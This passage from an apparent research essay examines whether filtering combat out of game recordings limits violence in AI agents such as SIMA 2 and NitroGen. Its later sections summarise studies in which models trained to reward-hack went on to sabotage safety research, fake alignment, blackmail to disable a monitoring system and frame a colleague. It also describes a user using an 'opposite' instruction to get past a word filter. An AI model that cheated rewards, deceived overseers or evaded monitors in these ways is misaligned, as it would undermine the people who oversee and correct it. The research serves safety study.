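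A pretrained model can also put violent words back into the training data. Players don't write down their thoughts as they play, so the SIMA 2 team had Gemini Pro, a larger model, add reasoning and dialogue to a selection of recordings. Gemini models also wrote extra labels for other recordings. If a developer deletes every instruction to fight but keeps the footage of fights, a labelling model may describe a player's swing as an attack. The developer would have to filter the text again after labelling.

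Users can also get around a word list. In one demonstration, Gemini Pro directed the SIMA 2 agent, and a user told the pair to do the opposite of every later instruction. When the user said to go right, the agent went left. After an order like that, "spare the pig" would mean "kill the pig", and a filter that looks for violent words would miss it.

### Knowing what to do but failing to do it

The two untuned Gemini models had the vocabulary for actions but usually could not carry them out, and both failed at more than 90% of tasks. Flash-Lite, which the team later turned into SIMA 2, was the weaker of the two, with a success rate of 3.2%.

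That result is a year old, but newer tests show a similar gap. *PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen open models on 5,734 independently made games, most of them obscure enough that the models are unlikely to have memorised a walkthrough. The models made meaningful progress in only a minority of the games. They often misjudged where things were, chose the wrong controls or failed to adapt when something didn't work. Slow thinking can't explain these failures, because the test software paused each game while the model chose its next action. But the largest of these models has only about 30 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

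*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent systems, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in different versions of a Minecraft setup. In the main version, the model looks at screenshots and uses a keyboard and mouse while the game keeps running. The second version pauses the game while the model thinks. The third keeps the game running but replaces the screenshots with text reports, and the keyboard and mouse with ready-made commands for actions such as mining a block.

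The table gives each model's average score out of 100 on eight stages of survival play, which lead up to defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final monster.

| Model | Screen and keyboard, game running | Screen and keyboard, game paused | Text and commands, game running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 21.0 | 48.0 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 12.8 | 21.4 | 35.0 |
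| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 |

Each model has the same knowledge of Minecraft in every column, but text and commands raised the scores to between 1.7 and 2.7 times those with the screen and keyboard. Pausing the game helped less, and DeepSeek's score fell. With commands and pauses, Claude reached 81.0 and fully completed five of the eight stages, while no system completed a stage with the screen and keyboard.

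The commands came with text reports, so part of the gain may come from better information about the world rather than easier movement. Xie and colleagues also ran each task only once per version, which makes small differences unreliable. But the gap between the first and third columns is large for all four models.

Some stages require violence, such as one that asks the agent to collect blaze rods and ender pearls, which players normally get by killing monsters. The models were weakest where they had to react quickly. On maps that demand fast decisions, average scores never rose above 5 out of 100 while the game was running, even with commands. A general model is therefore likely to fight poorly in real time, even if it knows a lot about sword fighting. Leaving fights out of an agent's training recordings could help keep it bad at fighting, although Claude's score of 30.3 with a keyboard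 and mouse suggests that this protection will weaken as general models get better at using a screen.

### Killing a dragon through code

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which four agents finished Minecraft without a screen or keyboard. All four ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model. The researchers put them in a new, randomly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times.

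Each agent wrote a short program, ran it, and read the text that came back, such as the agent's position or health or an error message, before writing the next program. Half of the team's 2,783 programs ran for 33.5 seconds or less. The programs used Mineflayer, a public library with basic commands for walking, digging, crafting and attacking. An add-on planned routes around obstacles.

Mineflayer's programmers had already supplied the movements that a SIMA agent must learn from recordings. Once one of the Gemini agents had decided to attack, it only had to call the right command. Changing which games are in a training set would not affect how that command works.

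The agents came up with the tactics. To reach the dragon they needed pearls from Endermen, tall monsters that teleport towards a player who looks at them. Three agents built shelters with ceilings too low for an Enderman to fit under, and let the monsters come to them. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals on stone pillars kept healing the dragon, and worked out how to climb up beside each pillar and punch the crystal. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and forty minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

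The instructions contained no strategy for the game. The agents had a web search tool, but no web source appears in their programs or chat messages. The agents probably drew on what Gemini had learned in pretraining, along with lessons from their own deaths. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. The model might do much worse in a game that nobody has written about.

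The agents had other advantages. The game was on Easy, so monsters did less damage, and Mineflayer revealed creatures and blocks hidden behind solid rock. Faldor and colleagues report only one run, and they think playing from the screen remains much harder. Still, the experiment shows that a general-purpose coding agent can fight its way through a game without the gameplay training that a SIMA agent needs. The run cost only about $520 for the four players at introductory list prices.

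These agents killed the dragon because they were instructed to, so the run is evidence of capability, not of a tendency to attack unprompted. But the instructions named only the dragon, and the agents had to kill other creatures to reach it. They knew or worked out which ones. A model with enough background knowledge can therefore fill in violent steps that its goal doesn't mention.

Code gives the developer a new way to limit violence. Programs can identify creatures by name, so the developer could make the library check the target before each attack, allowing attacks on zombies and refusing attacks on villagers. This is much harder with mouse clicks, because a click's target depends on what is on the screen. The check would not be foolproof. All four agents once jumped to their deaths on purpose to reset a stuck dragon, and agents that resourceful could probably find another way to harm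 a villager, such as digging away the ground underneath.

### Practice tasks that a model invents

Practice can also teach an agent movements that are missing from its recordings. *SIMA 2* describes a practice cycle in which a Gemini model called the "task setter" proposes tasks that the agent can probably carry out from where it is. A second Gemini model scores the attempts, with 50 or more counting as success, and the agent trains on its scored attempts.

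For ASKA, a Viking village game, the team prompted the task setter to focus on gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. The team chose these skills because they help a player progress, and gave no safety reason for leaving out fighting. After this practice, the agent got much further in the game than before and built a shelter within an hour. ASKA also involves combat, so a different team could have added "defend the village" to the prompt. A developer who excludes violent games could still introduce violence through a prompt like this.

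Asking the task setter to focus on peaceful skills doesn't forbid it from suggesting fights. The team also describes feeding test results back to the task setter so it can steer practice towards the agent's weaker skills. This helped the agent with ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. But SIMA 2 is also weak at combat, so if the tests included fights, this feedback might lead to training the agent to fight without anyone intending it. To prevent this, the developer could forbid violent tasks in the prompt and leave fights out of the tests that guide practice.

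The scoring instructions also matter. The scoring model grades the agent on whether it completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, so hitting a boar on the way to some berries should lower its score. Suppose a direct trip to the berries earns 80 points and a trip with a needless attack earns 65, and both count as successes. If the task is to find food, killing the boar may be the quickest way to succeed.

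A developer could tell the scoring model to give zero for any attack that nobody ordered. The model's knowledge of violence would then be useful, because it has to recognise an attack to mark it down. The team adjusted its scoring prompt to match people's preferences between pairs of recorded attempts, so a developer would also need to check whether those people objected to seeing a boar killed.

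The choice of games still has some influence on what the agent practises. Before the ASKA experiment, SIMA 2 had practised on tasks that people suggested. The team added more tasks by searching all the human recordings for moments when a player reached a goal, and pairing each moment with a nearby saved state of the game. This method could turn a recorded hunt into a hunting exercise. If the developer had left out the games with hunting, there would be no such recordings.

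The team also ran the cycle outside existing games, in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates explorable scenes from text descriptions. The agent practised in urban settings, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. The developer has no existing game to accept or reject here, so any rules about violence would have to cover the descriptions given to Genie 3 and the tasks set in the worlds it makes.

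### What choosing games still controls

For an agent that uses a keyboard and mouse, the choice of games still largely determines which movements it copies from people, how well it times them and what it does out of habit. But if a pretrained model supplies the language, the choice of games doesn't determine whether the agent understands an order to attack. For an agent that acts through code, the choice of games controls very little. The developer would have to limit the available commands, restrict the goals or filter the pretraining text. Filtering has so far worked better on facts than on practical skills.

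Nobody has measured how much of an agent's violence comes from each source. Comparing the two SIMA agents can't settle the question, because both trained on the hunts and fights in Valheim, and they differ in much more than their source of language. A better test would be to train two agents on the same peaceful recordings, one learning language from scratch and the other starting from a pretrained model, and then tell both to hit a boar. If only the second agent tried, the idea would probably have come from pretraining. If it tried but missed, researchers could give it a ready-made attack command to see whether it lacked only the movement.

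Pretrained models may also refuse some violent instructions, since companies commonly train them to decline harmful requests. It isn't clear whether the version of Gemini behind SIMA 2 had this training. If it did, long training on recordings of players doing as they are told might have weakened its refusals, as training on school maths problems did in the work of Maini and colleagues. *SIMA 2* reports the agent's results in coding, mathematics and science after gameplay training, but not how often it refuses harmful orders. Choosing peaceful games might help preserve refusals by giving the agent fewer examples of people obeying an order to hurt something.

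## Can a filter separate violence from ordinary play?

An agent can only copy attacks that are in its recordings, even if its pretrained model already understands the word "attack". A developer who wants to remove those attacks has to find them first, but players mix fighting with everything else they do. The developer can drop the whole game, cut the stretch of play that contains the fight, or remove or reword the instruction attached to that stretch.

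### What each operation leaves behind

In a hypothetical ten-minute recording from Valheim, the player gathers wood for five minutes, including ten seconds spent killing a boar, then hunts a deer for three minutes and repairs a wall for two. Dropping Valheim removes both kills, along with almost seven minutes of peaceful work. Dropping only the two violent stretches removes three minutes and ten seconds. Deleting only the words "hunt a deer" removes no play, and a filter that checks instructions will miss the boar because the instruction for that span is "gather wood". In both cases, the agent will still imitate the violence left in the recording.

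Mismatches like this are likely in real data. According to *SIMA 2*, descriptions written after play aren't tied to what the player intended at the time. Even a player following live instructions may hit something on the way. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 spans contain both an instruction to fight and a fight, and that 5% of the other 900 contain a fight without an instruction. A perfect instruction filter would delete those 100 spans but leave 45 of the 145 fights, or 31%.

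Deleting violent instructions but keeping the gameplay can even make an agent more violent when it has no instruction. Suppose the training data contains 100 encounters with a deer. In 60 of them the player hunts it under the instruction "hunt a deer", and in 40 the player walks past it under "gather wood". As in the earlier boar example, blanking a random 10% of the instructions for classifier-free guidance teaches the agent to hunt 60% of the time when it has no instruction. If a filter also erases "hunt a deer" from all 60 hunts, the blank examples become 60 hunts and four peaceful encounters, and the agent learns to hunt 94% of the time.

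Guidance would partly hide this, because it steers an instructed agent away from what it does without instructions. An agent told to gather wood would look more peaceful than before, but an agent without instructions would hunt almost every deer.

Cutting out a stretch of play avoids this problem, but the developer has to decide where a fight begins. In a deer hunt, a cut that starts at the first blow leaves the stalking in the data, while one that starts much earlier also removes ordinary walking. If the agent has memory, its training data also jumps from a live deer to a player picking up meat. NitroGen wouldn't have this last problem because it predicts the next 16 actions from a single frame, so each training example stands alone.

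### A verb filter on ten instructions

The simplest instruction filter is a list of forbidden verbs. The table applies such a list to ten instructions from *SIMA 2* and the earlier report by Abi Raad and colleagues. The list contains "attack", "kill", "fight", "hunt", "defeat", "hit", "cut" and "chop". For now, an instruction counts as violent if carrying it out normally injures a person, an animal or a monster.

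| Instruction | Violent? | Flagged? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hunt a deer" | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| "hunt a hog" | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| "defeat a greyling" | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| "fish" | Yes | No | Miss |
| "cut the potato" | No | Yes | False alarm |
| "use the knife to chop the carrots" | No | Yes | False alarm |
| "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay" | No | No | Correctly kept |
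| "mine limestone" | No | No | Correctly kept |
| "gather wood" | No | No | Correctly kept |
| "repair a wall" | No | No | Correctly kept |

Precision is the share of flagged instructions that are violent, here three out of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of violent instructions that the filter flags, here three out of four, or 75%.

This illustration uses a made-up verb list and ten instructions picked to include awkward cases, so the percentages don't show how well such a filter would work on a real collection. The errors are typical, though. Removing "cut" and "chop" from the list would raise precision to 100% on these ten instructions, but would also let "cut the villager" through. Adding "fish" would catch the fishing, but would also flag "cook the fish".

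A language model that reads the whole instruction could easily tell a potato from a deer, and would probably get most of these instructions right. The pitchfork instruction is harder because the player might ask for the pitchfork, grab it or knock the person down first, depending on the game. The instruction doesn't specify which, so even a very good reader would have to look at the recording.

### What should count as violence

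The scores change if the developer counts different victims. The table keeps the same ten instructions and the same verb list.

| What counts as violence | Violent instructions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuring people | 0 | 0% | Undefined |
| Injuring people or animals | 3 | 40% | 67% |
| Injuring people, animals or monsters | 4 | 60% | 75% |
| The same, plus taking things from people | 5 | 60% | 60% |

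All five flags are false alarms if violence means only harming people. If it also includes breaking things, then chopping trees and mining limestone count as violent, and a developer who filtered them out would lose much of what players do in a survival game.

Game rating systems, such as PEGI in most of Europe and ESRB in North America, already define violence. PEGI's criteria depend partly on the victim. According to AskAboutGames' *Content descriptors*, a guide for parents, a PEGI 12 game may show fairly detailed and realistic violence towards fantasy characters, but violence towards people must be moderate, without blood, injuries or an emphasis on pain. PEGI gives little weight to property damage. According to AskAboutGames' *PEGI Ratings*, a PEGI 7 game may include the bombing of a city if it doesn't show the harm to people, so knocking down buildings in Teardown is minor by that standard.

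PEGI's *Handbook for Coders & Contacts* (2008) describes an older version of the rating system, in which publishers answered yes-or-no questions about each game. Realistic violence towards a human-like or animal-like character led to a rating of at least 16, while realistic violence towards a fantasy creature such as a dragon led to a 12. A zombie that looked human counted as human. Under those rules, "hunt a deer" could have earned a stricter rating than "defeat a greyling" if the deer reacted to being hit as a real one would.

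These distinctions are useful, but they concern what a child sees, whereas behavioural cloning copies what the player does. In the same handbook, violence counted as unrealistic if the victim vanished in a puff of smoke, which could lower a rating from 16 to 12. A bloodless boxing match within the rules of the sport was also rated 12 and a realistic beating in the street 16, though an agent might learn the same punches from both.

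PEGI's top category comes closer to what a developer might worry about. *What do the labels mean?* reserves the 18 rating for gross violence, apparently motiveless killing and violence towards defenceless characters. The last two depend on why the attacker acts and whether the victim can resist, which matter for an agent's behaviour however the scene looks. Removing only PEGI 18 games would target some of the worst examples to imitate, but would keep nearly all ordinary combat.

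A rule based on age ratings can also admit different content when the rating criteria change. In TechRadar's *The secret world of video game age ratings and banning games*, the head of Britain's Games Rating Authority explains that any realistic-looking violence towards a human used to get a 16 rating. Now a game, typically one in a fantasy setting, can get a 12 if it shows no blood, injuries or obvious suffering. A developer who accepts everything up to PEGI 12 would therefore include fights that would once have been rated 16.

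The age number has also become a worse measure of violence. For games submitted since June 2026, PEGI (2026) also considers in-game purchases, paid random items, rewards for coming back every day and unrestricted chat. A gentle farming game could get a higher number because of its shop, and a filter based on the number would then reject it. PEGI's separate violence symbol is a better guide. However, the PC game store Steam doesn't use PEGI, so a developer who collects PC games may find no rating for some of them.

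ESRB's *Ratings Guide* defines "intense violence" as graphic, realistic-looking conflict and "fantasy violence" as violence in situations easy to tell apart from real life. In "cartoon violence", the victim comes away unharmed, according to Game Developer's *ESRB adds four new content descriptors to game ratings*. ESRB doesn't intend these labels as a complete list of what a game contains, so a missing label doesn't prove that a game is peaceful.

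Games with low age ratings can also contain plenty of fighting. The ESRB rates Minecraft as suitable from age 10, according to Engaged Family Gaming's *The ESRB Ratings*, even though its players kill zombies and hunt animals. A more useful measure for training would be how many minutes per hour players spend hitting something that looks like a person or an animal. Rating boards don't publish that figure, so the developer would have to estimate it from the recordings.

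### The cost of dropping whole genres

Sorting games by genre is quicker than checking them one at a time. Action role-playing and action-adventure games together make up 44.1% of NitroGen's 40,000 hours. Dropping both genres leaves about 22,400 hours.

Genre is a poor proxy for violence. Suppose that fighting fills 40% of the dropped hours and 20% of the rest (these shares are invented). The developer would then discard 10,560 hours of ordinary play along with 7,040 hours of fighting, and keep another 4,480 hours of fighting. The filter's precision would be 40% and its recall 61%. Platform games, which often involve fighting too, would grow to about a third of the remaining data.

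The agent would also lose practice at skills that have peaceful uses. Players in a fight react quickly, keep a moving target in view and judge distances, which an agent also needs to do to catch a falling object or cross a busy road. Sports and racing games could replace some of this practice. The agent might also get worse at moving around 3D worlds, since this filter would remove the games that probably helped NitroGen most with navigation.

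Judging each game individually would be more accurate, and although the list has over 1,000 games, a small team could cover more than half of the hours in a few weeks. Magne and colleagues report that 91 games have more than 100 hours each, and that 15 of those have more than 1,000. The 91 games therefore account for at least 22,600 hours, or 56% of the total. The team would have to be careful with the 15 largest, since a wrong decision about any one of them would affect at least 2.5% of the data.

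### Finding fights in the footage

If a game with some fighting stays in the training data, the developer has to find the fights. Watching all the recorded play would take too long. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 20 years to watch 40,000 hours at normal speed. The SIMA 2 team had five people rate each video when judging success, because raters don't always agree. Doing the same here would take 100 working years.

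The developer could easily search for the kind of on-screen text that Abi Raad and colleagues used in their automatic tests. In Valheim, a message about meat would identify many hunts, but not those in which a wounded animal got away. Some games show too little text for this to work. A more general method is to use a model that can analyze video, such as the one that scores SIMA 2's practice, to check whether the player hit anything alive.

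Labelling this much footage automatically is possible. Magne and colleagues used a network to read the players' inputs off the controller pictures in 71,000 hours of video. In a test on recordings from six games, its button readings were 96% accurate. But an attack is harder to recognise than a pressed button. The team could make 8 million training images by pasting controllers, which look much the same in every game, over game footage. Killings look different in each game. Mistakes also matter more, because training can average out an occasional misread button, but each fight the detector misses gives the agent another example to copy.

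To see how good a detector would have to be, suppose it finds 90% of the fighting and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary play. The table uses these assumed rates and the same invented shares of fighting as before. The last row covers the hypothetical case in which the NitroGen recordings came with instructions.

| Operation | Hours of fighting removed | Hours of fighting left | Hours of ordinary play lost |
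|---|---|---|---|
| Drop both genres | 7,040 | 4,480 | 10,560 |
| Drop flagged stretches | 10,370 | 1,150 | 1,420 |
| Drop or reword instructions, keeping the play | 0 | 11,520 | 0 |

Even this imperfect detector leaves about a quarter as much fighting as the genre filter and saves more than 9,000 hours of ordinary play. But the 1,150 hours of fighting it leaves may still be enough for an agent to learn from. In the NitroGen transfer test, the network trained from scratch on 30 hours of one game must have had some success in combat, because a relative improvement over it couldn't be calculated if its success rate were zero. The detector would have to find more than 99.7% of the fighting to leave less than 30 hours in the whole collection. The comparison is rough, because the leftover fights would come from many games with different controls.

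False alarms are a bigger problem in peaceful collections. If only 2% of the play were fighting, the same detector would be wrong about 73% of the stretches it flagged. The developer would lose only about 5% of the ordinary play, but the detector would probably mistake other fast, close-up activity, such as chopping wood or herding animals, for fighting. The agent would therefore lose more practice at those tasks than at walking or using menus.

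A good score on test footage doesn't guarantee a good filter, as Chen and colleagues found with one of their text classifiers. A detector that does well on realistic shooting games could still fail on footage of a cartoon goat.

A safer check is to have people watch a random sample of what remains after filtering. If they find no fighting in 300 one-minute clips, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remaining clips contain any. In the example above, 1% of the remaining play is still about 280 hours. Lowering that limit to 30 hours would require about 2,800 clips with no fighting, or 47 hours of watching, which would cost little compared with collecting the data.

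## Does fighting in games change how an agent behaves elsewhere?

Filtering fights out of recordings takes time and leaves the developer with less training data, and it has little benefit if the agent will only play games in which people expect it to fight. The bigger worry is that an agent trained by attacking things in games might treat force as a normal way to get something done in a home, a factory or another simulation.

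The worry amounts to a comparison between two agents that differ only in whether their training included combat. Both get a peaceful scene and an ordinary instruction, and the quantity of interest is

p(attack | scene, instruction, trained with combat) − p(attack | scene, instruction, trained without combat)

If this difference is close to zero, excluding violence from training does little to change how the agent behaves outside games, although it could still leave the agent less able to carry out an order to hurt someone. If the difference is large, there are two likely explanations. The agent may have learned a habit, repeating a movement from a game when something in a kitchen, for example, resembles a scene from that game. In that case, the behavior should appear only in settings that look like the game. Or the agent may have drawn a broader lesson, such as that it is the kind of agent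 that gets its way by force, which could affect its behavior anywhere.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some language models have learned something like this broader lesson. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment*, which repeats parts of the experiment, mentions praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour elsewhere, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

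Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The table adds the closest equivalent in a game recording.

| What the user asks for | What the assistant supplies | Misbehaviour on unrelated questions | Closest case in a game |
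|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes | Player kills a boar under "gather wood" |
| Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | Almost none | Player kills a boar under "hunt a boar" |
| Ordinary code | Secure code | Almost none | Player walks past the boar under "gather wood" |

Betley and colleagues suggested that training on insecure code does no wider damage when the request includes a reason for it, because the model can then account for the answer without assuming malice. By the same reasoning, most violence that a game's rules permit should be fairly harmless to train on. A player who hunts a deer on request is following the user's instructions, and a model that has learned what a survival game is can account for the kill without assuming cruelty. Recordings are riskier when the player hurts something nobody asked them to hurt.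 A developer persuaded by the analogy would first search for violence in recordings with peaceful instructions, and might leave the requested hunts in the training data.

But the analogy is loose. Killing a boar in a game harms nobody outside it, unlike insecure code, which harms the person who asked for help. The users in the experiment also explained their reasons, while the rules of a game are mostly unstated.

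Training a model on harmful output that users requested for legitimate reasons also prevents less misalignment than it first seemed to. *Conditional misalignment* reports seven training runs of GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for legitimate purposes. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the team added a note about preparing class materials, similar to the training requests, an average of 7.1% of answers to the same questions were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

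The same work tested mixtures of good and bad data, which are closer to the blend of gameplay and ordinary data behind SIMA 2. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When it was also instructed to format its answers like Python code, the figure rose to 25.0%. With the same instruction, it was 22.3% when insecure code made up only a fifth of the examples.

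The trigger can also be an everyday topic, such as fish. In another mixture, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned replies to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

An agent trained partly on fights might therefore answer questions about violence well in conversation but behave differently when choosing actions from an avatar's point of view. Researchers would have to test it in that setting to find out.

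### When cheating pays

In the code experiments, the model imitated bad examples. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can also learn bad behaviour because the behaviour earns a reward. The best-studied case is reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in this way, in exercises from the company's real training, also misbehaved more widely. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Telling the models that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Varied safety training also helped, but according to *Conditional misalignment*, some misbehaviour remained in particular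 contexts.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) rebuilt the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, along with hints about how to cheat. They then tested it in situations that involved no programming. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. In another, it worked for a trading firm and could get the firm to expand its use of AI by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules.

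Models from five training runs without permission to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehaviour. When the training prompt permitted cheating, models still cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. This again suggests that an act does less damage when its context makes it acceptable. An agent that earns points for killing a monster in a game where that is the aim is more like the models with permission.

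Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance, by training another copy of the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than any of the models that had not trained on the documents. Evidently, what a model says about an act does not reliably predict how practising the act will change it.

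Despite this result, an agent's background knowledge ("it's only a game") may still contain the effects of fighting. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned from ordinary text. When they instead used documents to create a new link, between cheating and a particular style of moral reasoning, it carried through the later training as intended. Ordinary text already presents fighting monsters in a game as play, so nothing would need overriding. But it also presents beating up a defenceless person as cruel, and a game that rewards this could activate the link with cruelty instead.

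Other teams have found weaker effects. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models readily learned to cheat, but misbehaved inconsistently in other ways. One of the worst models framed its colleague in 65% of trials but acted against the monitoring system in only 4%. The same training with the cheats disabled also made this model slightly worse, so cheating didn't cause all of the change. Jose and Stastny note that this team found no measurable benefit from giving the models permission to cheat.

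Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that models that learned to cheat at programming showed almost no other misbehaviour. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in a wide variety of programming environments where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat, and did so in some unfamiliar environments too. They scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test that it had also failed before the training. Telling a model that cheating was evil, while still rewarding it for cheating, didn't change this.

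Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, rather than a general disposition. If combat works the same way, an agent that learned to fight in one game would fight in another, as both SIMA agents did in Minecraft, but would not be particularly inclined to hit people in a kitchen. Yudelson and Ivanov warn that their training may have been too weak. The same two models did become broadly misaligned when they imitated bad examples, as Betley's models had. This is a reason to worry more about imitation, which is how most game agents learn to fight.

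### What kind of agent the model takes itself to be

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examines why training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior elsewhere. After GPT-4o was trained to give wrong advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on wrong health or legal advice had the same effect, but training on correct advice in the same fields did not.

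The team used a tool that breaks the network's internal activity down into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it in the misaligned models removed most of their misbehaviour. Some reasoning models wrote about playing a "bad boy" before giving a harmful answer.

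A pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and on this account, training it on bad examples shifts it towards the kind of character who would produce them. Recordings of play might shift an agent built on such a model in the same way. If the agent trains on thousands of scenes in which it attacks whoever is in its way, the character that best fits those scenes may be a violent one.

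Several things make this less likely for recorded games. Wang and colleagues used mostly artificial examples that were uniformly bad. When they trained on data from real people instead, the misbehaviour spread only if training had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Recorded play comes from real people, and most of it is harmless. A series of key presses also gives little evidence of anyone's character. The written reasoning that Gemini adds to some of SIMA 2's recordings could give more, because a sentence such as "The boar is blocking the path, so I will kill it" describes a character. A developer could check those passages with fairly little effort.

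*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that training on a narrow set of harmful examples also broadly misaligns models that take in both images and text. The harmful behaviour depended on only a few directions in the models' internal activity, and the paper examines whether steering against those directions or training on harmless examples can undo the misalignment. It also warns that small shifts could add up because developers retrain agents repeatedly.

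NitroGen is a very different kind of agent, with about 500 million parameters and no text input. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving it more than one frame, probably because the current frame in an action game usually shows well enough what to do. This design gives the model no obvious way to form an idea of its own character. It would more plausibly carry over habits from fighting, and only to scenes that resemble a fight.

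Such habits could still be dangerous, because a person holding a hammer who steps towards a robot looks quite like an enemy in an action game. Magne and colleagues varied the brightness, colour and angle of their training images. This helps a policy handle unfamiliar images, but it may also make the policy's habits a little less tied to the exact look of a game.

The two kinds of agent need different filters. A policy that only reacts to pictures responds to how the victim looks, so realistic fights against people are the worst material for it, even if the rules of the game fully justify them. For an agent built on a language model, the meaning of the act probably matters more than the victim's appearance, so unprovoked cruelty to a cartoon villager could do more harm than a realistic boxing match between willing opponents.

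### From games to robots

This question matters more if game agents are later used outside games. *SIMA 2* presents its agent as a step towards agents that work in the physical world, for example in robotics. Frederic Besse of Google DeepMind told reporters that the eventual aim is a new generation of agents inside robots (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, is open-minded about this, remarking in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

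Genie 3, which generates worlds that respond to an agent's key presses in real time, has been used to test agents in settings between games and the real world. The landscapes and city scenes it made for SIMA 2 were photorealistic and could not have been in the agent's training data. In an earlier trial, described in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, a SIMA agent had to navigate to goals. Genie 3 had no information about the goals and only simulated the results of the agent's actions. These trials show that an agent's navigation skills can carry over from stylised games to realistic scenes, but they don't measure how it treats the people it meets there.

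A SIMA agent could not control a robot directly, because it outputs text that a program turns into key presses and mouse movements. A robot needs commands for its joints and grippers, so a developer would have to train the agent further on robot data. A habit of clicking on animals would not affect how a robot arm moves unless that training happened to connect the click with a similar movement. The agent is more likely to keep what it recognises, how it plans and what it takes itself to be.

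Further training on peaceful tasks might also undo some of the damage. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* reports, however, that after 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time when the prompt resembled the insecure code, roughly ten times its rate on ordinary questions. A household robot may make thousands of decisions a day, so even a rare lapse could matter. A robot that kept the agent's original prompt and first-person view would also keep two of the cues that were present when the agent fought in games.

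With NitroGen, the borrowing has so far been from robotics to games. Magne and colleagues adapted its design from GR00T N1, a robot model, and removed the parts that handle language and the state of the robot's body. Sharing a design doesn't transfer habits, which are in the trained weights, but it could make NitroGen easier to adapt for robots. Because NitroGen's weights are public, another team could restore the missing parts and continue training on robot data. The robot would start from a policy that had learned from a lot of combat.

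Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). It adds sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Only selected testers could use it at launch, according to Gangwar (2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*), but the company has since opened it to some subscribers and to developers.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page suggests generating worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills, and argues that practice in more lifelike worlds brings agents closer to working in the physical world. It also shows an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan for a task and Genie 4 simulates a robot carrying it out.

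The page is much less specific about violence. It mentions strict guardrails and safety evaluations to prevent "harmful or malicious content", but doesn't say whether an ordinary fight would count. It also doesn't discuss what an agent may practise in these worlds. A rule about what people may generate doesn't settle that, because an agent could shove someone in a scene that began as a peaceful street.

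### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have trained embodied agents with and without game combat and then compared them in a peaceful or realistic setting. All the evidence above on spreading misbehaviour comes from models that write text or code.

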